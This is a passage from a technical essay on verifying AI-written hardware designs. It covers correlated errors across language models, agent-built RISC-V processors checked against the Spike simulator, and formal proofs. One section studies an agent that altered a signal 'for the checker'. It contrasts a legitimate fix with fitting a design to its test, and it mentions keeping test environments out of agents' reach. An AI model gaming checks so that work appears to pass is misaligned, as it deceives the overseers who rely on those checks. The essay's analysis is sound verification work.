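The precision of the specification also matters. After a pilot, Sion and April rewrote the documents specification to spell out four subtle interactions, which left the builder less to misread. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured how a more detailed specification affects the tests. Models wrote small Python functions from short requests, and another model call wrote tests from either the same request plus an instruction to cover edge cases or a detailed list of rules. With the detailed rules, the repaired code was correct 38 percentage points more often, and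 the false alarm rate was 0 percent instead of 33 percent.

The content of the rules mattered more than their format. Tests written with the rules in a plain paragraph caught 27 of 30 bugs, while those from a tester that planned its cases without the rules caught 2. But the model that wrote the functions had never seen the rules, so many of these bugs probably came from gaps in the request rather than misreadings of it. The finite-element specifications were detailed, down to the order of the numbers in each array. Vague wording is therefore unlikely to account for most of the 71 cases, though a model that doesn't understand the physics can still misread an exact definition.

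Finally, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was a strong builder for its tasks, whereas some models in the finite-element study struggled with theirs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, got only 32.9 percent of its single-pass programs right. A stronger model submits fewer wrong programs, but its tests don't necessarily become more independent. Claude Opus 5 had the fewest wrong submissions of the six models, yet in more than a third of those submissions its checks shared an error or an untested assumption with the program.

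## Whether different models make different mistakes

Sion and April's builder didn't misread anything, so their second provider had no misreadings to catch. The case for having another developer's model write the checks depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have mostly measured outside hardware.

A wrong design gets past its tests if the author of the tests got the same point wrong, and in the same way. For a point that the tests exercise,

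P(false pass | wrong design) = P(check also wrong | wrong design) × P(same error | both wrong).

Multiple-choice studies are good for measuring how often two wrong answers match, but studies in which many models write the same program are better for measuring how often two models fail together.

### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models on three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The third contains 20 models' ratings of how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

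For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Leaving out the other questions keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60 percent. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and the average there was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent expected by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, however, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

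Kim and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement while holding the others fixed. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The regression predicts that two HELM models of average accuracy from different developers will match on 60.2 percent of the questions both get wrong, and on 73.7 percent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate.

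Models sold under different brand names may still be the same model. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

The same study also had models grade each other's answers. A judge model answered each question itself and accepted another model's answer if the two matched, acting as a reference model. The judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. In a testbench, the wrongly accepted answers would be false passes and the wrongly rejected ones would be false alarms.

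### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency. If two models have accuracies a and b and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on a share of questions equal to

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

For two models with 90 percent accuracy this is 82 percent, and for two with 50 percent accuracy it is 50 percent. Error consistency subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, c_obs, and divides by the most that the difference could be:

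κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of the questions. If each is 90 percent accurate, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. If each is 50 percent accurate, κ is 0.41 / 0.5, or 0.82, because accuracy explains much less of the agreement.

Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, instead counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This suits a testbench, because a test would fail in that case. With four options per question, the expected agreement for the two models with 90 percent accuracy becomes 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 81.3 percent. CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

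More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too. All nine judge models that Goel and colleagues tested also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after a correction for those models' actual accuracy.

CAPA's correction treats all questions as equally hard. If some are harder than others, two unconnected models will score above zero for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. A high score makes one model a weaker check on the other whatever the cause, but switching to another developer's model helps only if the cause is something the first two models share and the new one doesn't.

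*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three developers, estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined an error as this probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Dropping the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation.

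Spiro suggests three explanations: the models learned from much the same internet text, human feedback trained them towards similar habits, and they all use the transformer architecture. The study tested none of them. Its measure also inflates the correlations. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer about 50 percent will both be about 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly. Part of the correlation may therefore come from events that were hard for anyone to foresee.

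### Few ways to misread a sentence

A chip design is an open-ended answer, so two wrong designs needn't match. But engineers and models read a specification sentence by sentence, and most sentences have only a few plausible readings. For example, the timer's specification might be read as raising the interrupt at the fourth edge or the fifth. Two models that both get this wrong will nearly always make the same error, so the matching rate could well be higher than HELM's 60 percent. Two models that both get a long calculation wrong are less likely to match, because there are many more ways to get it wrong.

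Differences elsewhere between the design and the check don't expose an error they share. Suppose both put the interrupt at the wrong edge, and the design also has a faulty reset. The check fails, the agent repairs the reset, and the check then passes with the interrupt still wrong. A repair loop therefore tends to remove the errors that only one side has and keep the ones they share.

### The missile program again

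In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these 48 never failed on a million random inputs. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

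Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

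Ron and colleagues published counts of the pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. In the only grouping that fits those counts, 16 programs (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust) failed identically, and two others formed a separate pair. If one of the 16 were a design and its reference model were picked at random from the other 47 programs, the chance of picking one of the other 15 would be 32 percent. If it were one of those 15, a million tests would probably show no difference between the design and the model.

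Changing the agent system or the language helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 65 percent of those from the same agent system failed identically, compared with 55 percent of those from different systems. The figures were 62.5 percent for pairs in the same language and 55.5 percent for pairs in different languages. The choice of agent system still mattered a great deal. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so any of them would have exposed the circle mistake.

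### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

One specification from the 1980s can't show how common such groups are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed.

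If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, unrelated failures would overlap on F₁F₂/T tests on average. The researchers scored each pair of programs by subtracting this number from the actual overlap and dividing by the standard deviation. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share 0.9 failures by chance. If they share all three, the score is 3, the highest possible with ten tests. The average score over all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of edge-case tests, which allows higher scores.

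They also had groups of three programs vote, and calculated the resulting improvement as a share of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

| What varied | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models brought the largest gain, but that gain was less than half of the possible improvement. Asking a model to think step by step or to be unconventional made hardly any difference.

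Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to contradict Kim and Goel. Nogueira and colleagues think stronger models avoid simple mistakes that weaker ones share. The measures also differ, because two programs can fail the same test with different outputs, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only identical wrong answers. A mistake in a multiple-choice answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error. The models in the programming study were mostly small or old, so it isn't clear which pattern would hold for the strongest models of 2026.

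### Seventeen models on VerilogEval

The closest evidence for Verilog comes from NVIDIA's *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 17 models ten attempts at each of VerilogEval's 156 problems, without letting them test or repair their code. The best single model solved 148 problems, and all 17 together solved 150.

The researchers conclude that combining models could nearly eliminate functional failures. This is true for weak models, one of which left 111 problems unsolved, but the best model would gain little, since the other 16 models together solved only two of the eight problems it couldn't.

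The paper's figures imply a minimum for how often both models fail on the same problem, though it doesn't report the rate itself. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 9.2 percent of its attempts and GPT-5.3 Codex on 11.0 percent. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 1.0 percent of paired attempts. But six problems, 3.8 percent of the benchmark, were never solved, so the actual rate is at least 3.8 percent.

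Some of those six problems may be faulty. One requires eight D flip-flops, which are among the simplest storage circuits, yet all 170 attempts failed. A defect in the problem or its testbench seems more likely than a shortcoming shared by every model, especially since Kong and colleagues found trusted testbenches in RTLLM that contradict their specifications.

Pass rates by circuit type are a more robust sign that different models struggle with the same problems. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each passed 68 to 72 percent of their attempts at sequential logic, where timing matters, and at least 97 percent of their attempts at arithmetic. Liu and colleagues report that circuit types rank in much the same order of difficulty for every family of models.

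Other hardware studies do find differences between models, but mostly in errors that ordinary tools catch. In *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026), which covers 32 models, failed code from proprietary models most often contained syntax errors that surfaced late in processing, while failed code from open-weight models more often referred to modules that didn't exist. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) reports that one Qwen model tended to get numerical and vector operations wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo tended to leave code incomplete. Synthesis software rejects a missing module no matter who wrote the testbench, so a second model is useful instead for catching code that compiles but does the wrong thing.

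None of this work measures how often two models produce the same wrong Verilog. In *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 102 papers, organising them around the choice of models, datasets, techniques and alignment with human requirements. They did not ask whether models fail together. OpenAI's GPT series accounted for 149 of the 179 uses of closed models in those papers, so few groups had tried a second closed family.

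### What each kind of difference removes

The sources of diversity act on different causes of a shared error.

| Who or what writes the check | Shared cause it can remove | Shared cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new conversation without the code | The designing agent's reasoning and code | The model's habitual misreadings |
| Same model, different prompt | A misleading instruction in the first prompt | The model's habitual misreadings |
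| Same model, reference model in Python or C++ | Mistakes peculiar to writing Verilog | The reading of the specification |
| Another developer's model | Habits peculiar to one model | Errors from common training text, hard or ambiguous sentences |
| A human engineer | Habits that models share but people don't | Ambiguous sentences, mistakes that people also make |

Writing the check in another language prevents fewer kinds of mistakes in hardware than it seems to. A Python program has no clock of its own, so its author can't confuse Verilog's two kinds of assignment, one for immediate updates and one for clocked updates. But someone still has to decide in which cycle the design's output should match the program's, and to do so they must read the same sentence about the timer.

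A human reader may also make mistakes similar to a model's, since models learn from text that people wrote. Spiro found that human forecasters before ChatGPT erred on much the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87, though over only five topics. The most relevant comparison would be to run the students' 27 missile programs and the agents' 48 on the same inputs, if anyone still has the students' code. A human engineer does have one clear advantage, because they can talk to the architect or the designer of the neighbouring block and learn something the specification doesn't contain.

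### The price of a weaker checker

Choosing a second model because it is different may mean accepting a less accurate one. In the 100-clause specification, the designing model misreads 5 clauses on average, 4.1 of them among the ten awkward ones. A weaker checker misreads 15. The assumptions are that each clause has only one wrong reading and that the tests cover every clause.

| Checking model | Shared misreadings | Design errors caught | False alarms |
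|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, same awkward clauses | 1.69 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Weaker, same awkward clauses (misreads 9 of the 10) | 3.75 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| Weaker, unrelated errors | 0.75 | 4.25 | 14.25 |

The weaker model is worse in every respect if it has trouble with the same clauses. If its errors are unrelated, it catches the most bugs but raises more than three false alarms for each bug it catches. An engineer might accept that for an expensive chip, but an automatic repair loop can't distinguish the false alarms from the real bugs.

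The programming results also favour checking how good a model is before checking how different its mistakes are. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 when voting, slightly below the 0.98 that the better model reached alone. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59 percent of the ideal gain from voting with three programs, so some combinations are much better than the average one. To find them, a project would have to test candidate models on problems like its own.

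### Voting and raising an alarm

Like voting on Verilog, voting on ordinary code, as *CoSPlay* (2026) describes it, relies on the assumption that wrong answers seldom match. The 16 identical missile programs are an exception, and any two of them would outvote a correct program in a group of three.

Disagreement is more useful as a reason to ask someone. *VClare* (2026) describes a system that groups one model's designs as VRank does, then finds the first test on which the two leading groups differ. For the timer, that would be a test with PERIOD set to 4, in which one group raises the interrupt at the fourth edge and the other at the fifth. If a person is available, the system asks them for a decision; otherwise it uses VRank's choice. The same procedure would work with designs from several developers' models, which should produce more disagreements to ask about.

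In Ron and colleagues' data, a majority vote gave at least one wrong answer in 31.5 percent of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Only 3.2 percent of the groups consist entirely of programs from the identical 16, and a few more may agree on a wrong answer through other faults. In most of the remaining failures, one program had the right answer but was outvoted. A chip team that investigated every disagreement could have found those errors before manufacture.

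## An agent-built processor checked against an outside simulator

The choice of a second model matters less if people outside the project have already written a reference model, as they often have for processors. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the instructions a processor must execute and what each one does to registers and memory. The open-source simulator Spike executes those instructions on an ordinary computer. Spike is older than any of the agents discussed here, so its errors can't have come from their designs.

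Verkor, a company that develops chip-design agents, used Spike this way in a project it published in March 2026. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how an agent, also called Design Conductor, built a RISC-V processor called VerCore in 12 hours without human help. All three authors work for Verkor, so the report is the company's own account.

### From 219 words to a processor

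A person wrote the 219-word requirements document. It specifies a simple processor with a five-stage pipeline, support for the basic 32-bit instructions and multiplication, a 1.6 GHz clock and an average of at most 1.5 cycles per instruction. It also requires an integration test showing that the design behaves like Spike, so it was a person who decided to use an outside reference.

The agent first wrote a design proposal covering each pipeline stage and its signals. A subagent in the same system then reviewed it. For the multiplier, the subagent traced seven scenarios through the pipeline by hand, found two major concerns but no critical problems, and approved the design. Krishna and colleagues don't name the models, so the same model may have written and reviewed the design.

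The agent then wrote the RTL one module at a time, with a testbench for each, and revised each module until its testbench passed. Up to this point, the RTL and the testbenches were based only on the agent's own reading of the requirements and the RISC-V manuals.

The agent brought in Spike only after that. It ran test programs on both Spike and the simulated design and compared their register writes and memory transactions. The programs included MD5, which computes a checksum, and CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark. Whenever the results differed, the agent used Python scripts to search the recorded signals for the cause.

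### An instruction that should not have run

A pipelined processor starts the next instructions before it has finished the current one. When the current one is a jump, the instructions after it in memory aren't the ones that should run next, so the processor has to discard any it has started. Engineers call this flushing the pipeline.

One test program contained this sequence, with addresses in hexadecimal:

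```
0x2008   jump to 0x2020
0x200c   write this address + 0x1000 to register x5   (must not run)
0x2010   another instruction                          (must not run)
0x2020   the program continues here
```

The design took the jump but didn't discard the instruction at 0x200c. That instruction reached the execute stage one cycle after the jump and wrote 0x300c to register x5 two cycles later. In Spike's record, the write at that position was 0x3224 to register x2. The agent traced the mismatch to the flush logic.

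The published proposal says that a taken jump flushes the instruction behind it, so this was probably an implementation error rather than a misreading of the manual. The module testbenches hadn't exposed it, perhaps because the fault lay in how the stages interact.

Spike finishes each instruction before it starts the next, so it has no pipeline to flush and can't make this mistake. A Python simulator written by the agent, rather than by an outside author, would most likely have caught the bug too.

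Using a simulator that the agent didn't write matters more when the agent misunderstands an instruction. Suppose an agent believes that a comparison treats its inputs as signed numbers, when the manual says unsigned. A simulator written by the agent would repeat the error, but Spike would expose it as soon as a test program compared two numbers for which the signed and unsigned results differ. Krishna and colleagues describe only the jump bug in detail and don't count the others, so it isn't clear whether Spike ever exposed a misreading of this kind.

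### What the comparison covered

The comparison with Spike covered VerCore's memory transactions and the values it wrote to registers in the programs the agent ran. It couldn't reveal an error in an instruction, or a combination of instructions, that none of those programs used.

The comparison with Spike did not cover timing. The requirements document calls for a "cycle-by-cycle" test, but Spike is an instruction-set simulator, which the OpenHW Group, a developer of open-source RISC-V processors, defines as a behavioural model of a processor. Spike records what the instructions do and in what order, but it does not model VerCore's pipeline. The testbench therefore has to wait for each instruction to finish and match it with Spike's next entry. The agent wrote the code that does this matching, and a mistake in it could leave some writes out of the comparison.

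The connection to the caches, the fast memories next to the processor, also depended on an interpretation of the document that Spike couldn't check. The document specifies the width of the two cache interfaces and when within a clock cycle their signals must be valid, but not how many cycles a cache takes to respond. The proposal follows `cache_model.v`, in which an instruction arrives in the same cycle as the request. It's unclear from the report who wrote that file. If the agent did, the processor and the simulated cache share the same assumption about response time, much like the timer and its testbench. A real cache that responded a cycle later could break the processor even though every comparison with Spike had passed.

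The same is true of VerCore's reset address, 0x2000, which doesn't appear in the requirements. The test program with the faulty jump was also near that address, so it would have run even if the rest of a chip used a different starting point.

Language models may also have learned from open-source RISC-V processors, and perhaps from Spike. That would make a processor easier to write, but it would weaken the check only if the model had learned an error from Spike.

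### A signal changed for the checker

One line in the proposal shows the agent designing with the check in mind. The signal `wb_reg_write` goes high when an instruction writes a register, but the proposal keeps it low if the destination is register x0, "to avoid x0 writes in spike_checker". In RISC-V, x0 always reads as zero and the processor discards anything written to it. Spike's record apparently leaves out such writes, so without this rule the comparison would have reported an error in a correct processor.

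The rule is a correct design choice, even though the stated reason for it is the checker. It doesn't change how programs behave, because the register file, the block that stores the registers, already ignored writes to x0. It doesn't weaken the check either, because the same signal controls the real write. If the agent had mistakenly kept the signal low for another register, that register wouldn't have received its value, and Spike's record would have contained a write that VerCore's lacked.

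If the agent had changed only a copy of the signal that the testbench watches, it would have been fitting the design to the check, and the comparison could have passed while the processor wrote something else. The agent could also have left the circuit alone and had the testbench skip x0, as it did in one of its debugging scripts. In either case, the agent decides which events reach the comparison, so a person should review each exception. The x0 exception can be checked with one look at the RISC-V manual.

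### What Verkor reported

The finished design reached 1.48 GHz in a model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, short of the 1.6 GHz goal, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. According to Krishna and colleagues, all test programs had passed the comparison with Spike before the agent began optimising for speed. They don't list the programs or say how much of the design these tests exercised.

The title calls the processor Linux-capable, but the report describes no attempt to run Linux, and the requirements don't mention interrupts, which an operating system normally needs. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* notes that nobody had manufactured the chip. Verkor planned to release the RTL, which would let outsiders run their own tests.

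### An accelerator with no simulator

Verkor's next project shows how much harder this becomes without a simulator like Spike. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026) presents four designs by a newer version of the agent. The largest, VerTQ, is an accelerator for running language models. It implements TurboQuant, a Google algorithm that compresses the intermediate results a model stores and reuses for each new word. The agent worked for about 80 hours, starting from the TurboQuant paper, a set of instructions and an existing software implementation.

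The agent was instructed to verify VerTQ against that software. The software existed before the agent started, so it can't have inherited errors from the design. But Krishna and colleagues don't say who wrote it, and it is also somebody's interpretation of the paper. For individual modules, the agent used "reference Python implementations", whose author isn't named either. If the agent wrote them, they could share its misreadings. To test the whole system, the agent used data captured from Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, so at least those inputs weren't invented for the test.

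VerTQ's reference was also harder to use than Spike. VerCore computes with whole numbers, so a single wrong bit is a bug. VerTQ uses less precise numbers to save space, so its results differ slightly from the software's even when it works as intended. The agent had to trace each difference and decide whether it was a bug or acceptable rounding. Most were reasonable trade-offs, according to the report. One was a bug, a formula for negative exponentials that was too inaccurate in some cases, and the agent replaced it. But this process lets the designer help decide which differences count as bugs, and a misreading with a small numerical effect could pass as rounding.

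The other three designs differ in how much of the expected behaviour came from outside.

| Design | Source of the expected results | What rested on the agent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore processor | Spike | Cache timing, reset, comparison code |
| AES encryption core | Test values from NIST, the US standards institute, and a Python cryptography library | Timing of inputs and outputs |
| Floating-point adder | The agent's own model, built on the numpy library | How to treat numbers too small for the normal format |
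| VerTQ accelerator | Existing software, and Python models by an unnamed author | Interfaces, acceptable error |
| Network switch that adds up data from several packets | The agent's own tests | Anything the user's instructions left open |

The agent ran about 918,000 test cases on the adder and 23,000 packets through the switch. More tests make omissions less likely but don't make the expected results more independent.

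The switch had the most detailed instructions of the four, including the packet format and the order in which results go out. The detail made the agent less likely to misread them, which was useful because nothing else would have exposed a misreading.

### Other agent-built processors

Hsu, an unaffiliated researcher, had an agent build a simple processor that executes one instruction per cycle, and checked it against a reference trace based on the instruction set. Later pipelined versions had to match it instruction by instruction. Two studies from late 2026 involved more ambitious processors and different checks.

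*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, October 2026) describes agents that turned a simple RISC-V processor into one that starts up to three instructions per cycle and runs them out of order. A person set the goals and approved the work. When several agents worked together, GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while a Qwen model did the implementation. The team ran the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to act as another circuit.

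The tests compared each completed instruction's address and register result with those from a reference model written in Python for the project. Itoh and Kadomoto don't name the model's author, but they say agents carried out the verification, so an agent may well have written it. The final acceptance test required two FPGA runs to give the same output as a full simulation of the same RTL. This can catch a faulty FPGA build but not a misreading of the specification, because both outputs come from the same RTL.

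The implementer and the reviewer were models from different developers, in line with the argument for model diversity. The paper reports 24 reviews for three of the changes but not which errors the reviewers caught, so it can't show whether using models from different developers helped.

One error got past the early tests. A change to the circuits that predict what a program will do next made the processor faster in a run of 10 CoreMark iterations, but over 8,000 iterations the processor needed 9.98 percent more cycles than it had without the change. The slowdown began at iteration 238, when part of the processor got stuck in a state that made some memory reads wait unnecessarily. The results were all still correct, so checking them against an instruction-set simulator would not have caught the error. The FPGA run revealed the problem more than three hours before the full simulation did.

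In the second study, *From Seed to BLOOM* (November 2026), Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues let agents improve BOOM, an out-of-order RISC-V processor that people at Berkeley had developed for over a decade. Each round used either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, chosen at random. The result, BLOOM, ran a standard set of demanding programs 2.34 times as fast as BOOM, assuming the clock speeds estimated for an older 130-nanometre process. In a more modern 16-nanometre process, its slowest signal path was about 14 percent longer than BOOM's.

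Cui and colleagues tested every new version with a public set of short RISC-V programs and 128 excerpts from the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark suite. The agents couldn't access or change the test environment. This removes a weakness of VerCore's check, in which the designing agent also wrote the comparison code. The excerpts total fewer than 4 billion instructions. For the final check, the researchers ran the suite's integer programs in full on FPGAs, a total of more than 30 trillion instructions.

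The agents fixed most bugs on their own but needed human guidance on a few complex ones that appeared in the full runs. The paper doesn't describe these bugs. The shorter tests, which cover only about one instruction in 10,000, had presumably missed them.

Even 30 trillion instructions leave some behaviour largely untested. Two of the agents' changes relax how BLOOM handles instructions that control the order of memory accesses, which matters mainly when another core or device reads the same memory. Programs that run mostly on a single core provide little evidence about whether these changes are correct. The paper gives no reason to think they are wrong, but their correctness depends more on the agents' reading of the RISC-V rules than a reader might assume from the number of instructions.

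### What a simulator misses

*VSPECTOR* (Jia, You and colleagues, September 2026) checks processors against the RISC-V documents without a simulator. A language model splits the text into individual rules, finds the RTL that implements each one and judges whether it complies. The researchers applied the system to CVA6 (the processor with the page-table walker bug) and XiangShan (a faster open-source design). It reported 217 violations. The researchers checked each by hand and found that 148 were real. These came from 73 separate bugs, 42 of them new. The processors' developers had fixed or confirmed 30 of the new ones.

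For comparison, Jia and colleagues ran DiveFuzz, a tool that generates random programs and compares the processor's results with a simulator's. The simulator was Spike for CVA6 and NEMU for XiangShan. In 24 hours per processor, DiveFuzz ran more than 362,000 programs and found two of the 73 bugs, neither new.

This makes comparison with a simulator look less effective than it is. Both projects already have their own tools for such comparisons, so their developers had probably removed most of the bugs that this method finds easily, such as a missing flush after a jump. DiveFuzz also found four bugs that the rule-by-rule check had missed, though others had already reported all four.

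The reasons for the misses are more informative. Jia and colleagues looked up each of the 25 XiangShan bugs in NEMU's source code.

| XiangShan bugs | Why the comparison missed them |
|---|---|
| 9 | NEMU had the same bug |
| 7 | NEMU leaves the behaviour out, or copies it from the design |
| 9 | NEMU was right, but no test program triggered the bug |

The XiangShan team also maintains NEMU, so in nine cases a design and a reference model from the same team contained the same error. The study doesn't establish whether one person misread the rule, two people misread it separately, or someone copied the behaviour from one to the other. It also doesn't report how many of the 48 CVA6 bugs were shared with Spike, which people outside the CVA6 project wrote.

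Comparison with Spike would also have missed one of the seven bugs in the second row. When a performance counter overflows, the processor must eventually raise an interrupt. XiangShan loses the interrupt if software writes to a certain register in the same cycle. Spike and NEMU both treat these counters as permanently zero, which the specification allows, so neither can predict an overflow. A direct comparison would reject every correct overflow. To avoid these false alarms, XiangShan's test system copies the interrupt bit from the RTL into NEMU. NEMU then agrees with the design on that bit even when the design is wrong, which makes this an inherited error.

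VerCore couldn't have many of these bugs, because its requirements don't include interrupts or debugging features. But in six of the 42 new bugs, the processor accepts an instruction code that it should reject as illegal. Compilers don't normally produce such codes, so running MD5 or CoreMark wouldn't reveal such an error in VerCore either.

Using a language model to read the specification also leads to shared errors. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes violations and then reviews them twice, once against the documents and once against the code. The reviews cut 1,083 candidates to 217. In the 69 false reports that remained, the model had made the same misjudgment of the specification or the RTL in its reviews as in its first pass. In 24 of these, it read a rule too strictly. The researchers spent time on these false alarms, but a person could dismiss them. If the model misreads a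 rule so that faulty RTL appears to comply, it produces no report for anyone to check.

### When nobody has written a reference

Outside references exist where many companies build to the same standard. Tenstorrent, which designs RISC-V processors, offers a kit that compares any RISC-V design with an instruction-set simulator step by step. Formal models of the instruction set also exist. Encryption standards come with test values, and vendors sell ready-made checkers for common buses and network protocols.

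A new block seldom has an outside simulator to check it against. For example, nobody outside the project has a model of the timer and its interrupt, because the timer's specification applies to only one chip.

Most new blocks contain standard parts, which a project can test against outside references, as Verkor's agent did with AES. For the new behaviour and the connections between the parts, an agent has to rely on its own reading of the specification. In their March report, Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to move verification work to the start of a project, so that the agent has an integration test to guide its RTL. If people write that test from the specification before the agent begins, it can check the agent's reading against theirs.

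## Formal proofs and equivalence checks as a second reading

A comparison with Spike covers only the programs that somebody runs, and it works only for RISC-V processors. Formal tools have neither limit. A solver also can't misread the specification, because it works from a formal statement of what to prove. But if the model that designed the circuit also writes that statement, the statement may contain the same misreading as the design.

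### What the tools prove

A property checker searches all the states a design can reach after reset for one that violates an assertion. It rarely visits the states one by one. It often uses induction, showing that the assertion holds at reset and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next.

For example, a 4-bit counter might count from 0 to 9 and then return to 0. The assertion that the count never exceeds 9 passes both steps of induction. The assertion that the count is never 12 is also true, but induction fails on it, because a counter at 11 would go to 12 next and nothing has yet ruled out 11. An engineer or the tool must first find the stronger fact that the count never exceeds 9. Engineers call such a fact an invariant, and finding invariants is often the hardest part of a proof.

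An equivalence checker takes two descriptions of a circuit and tries to prove that they always give the same outputs. If the circuit has no memory, the checker uses a solver to search for inputs for which the two descriptions give different outputs. If no such inputs exist, the descriptions are equivalent. For Mali and Karfa's faulty adder, which ignored the incoming carry, the solver could return A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1.

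Circuits with memory again need induction. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) describes a checker that pairs up the registers of two designs and assumes each pair holds equal values. It must then show that the outputs agree and the registers are still equal one cycle later. If this fails, the checker searches a limited number of cycles after reset, normally eight, for an actual difference. If it finds none, it reports "bounded", which doesn't count as a proof.

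Suppose one counter returns to 0 after 9 and a faulty one returns to 0 after 10. An attempt to prove them equivalent by induction fails, but a search of the first eight cycles finds no difference because they agree until the tenth. The result would be the same for two counters that differ only in what they would do after 12, a value neither can reach. A bounded result can therefore come from either a faulty design or a correct one. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark that checks generated modules against known correct RTL, also guarantees equivalence only up to a certain depth.

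A list of assertions can leave out a requirement, so a design may satisfy them all and still be wrong. An equivalence proof has no such gaps for the outputs it compares, but it needs a complete second description of the circuit. With either tool, the value of the result depends on who wrote the assertions or the second description.

| Who wrote the statement | What a proof establishes | Errors that can remain |
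|---|---|---|
| The language model that wrote the RTL | Two texts by one author agree | Misreadings, errors copied from the RTL, missing assertions |
| Somebody else, as a C or Python reference model | The RTL computes what the reference model computes | Errors in the reference model, timing |
| Many people, as the formal specification of a standard | The RTL follows the standard as they understand it | Errors nobody has found yet, behaviour the standard leaves open |

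### One model writes the design and the statement

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so it makes no difference whether a person or a language model found the proof. In *CktFormalizer*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write circuits in Lean, along with formal specifications and proofs that the circuits match them.

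In one deliberately simple example of a formal proof, the circuit adds two 8-bit numbers and the formal specification defines the correct output as `a + b`. Lean accepts the proof immediately because the circuit and the specification use the same expression. If the written requirements had specified an adder that stays at 255 instead of wrapping round to 0, the circuit would be wrong but the proof would still be valid.

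In a pilot on 30 VerilogEval problems, the model wrote the circuit, the specification and the proof in one attempt. The kernel accepted 16 proofs, but only half of the 30 designs passed simulation, so at least one design with an accepted proof must have failed. The study doesn't explain why. The model may have misread the problem, but the proofs also cover only the Lean version of the circuit, not the SystemVerilog generated from it. Some of the simulation failures may have been false alarms, since 70 percent of the designs passed a separate equivalence check.

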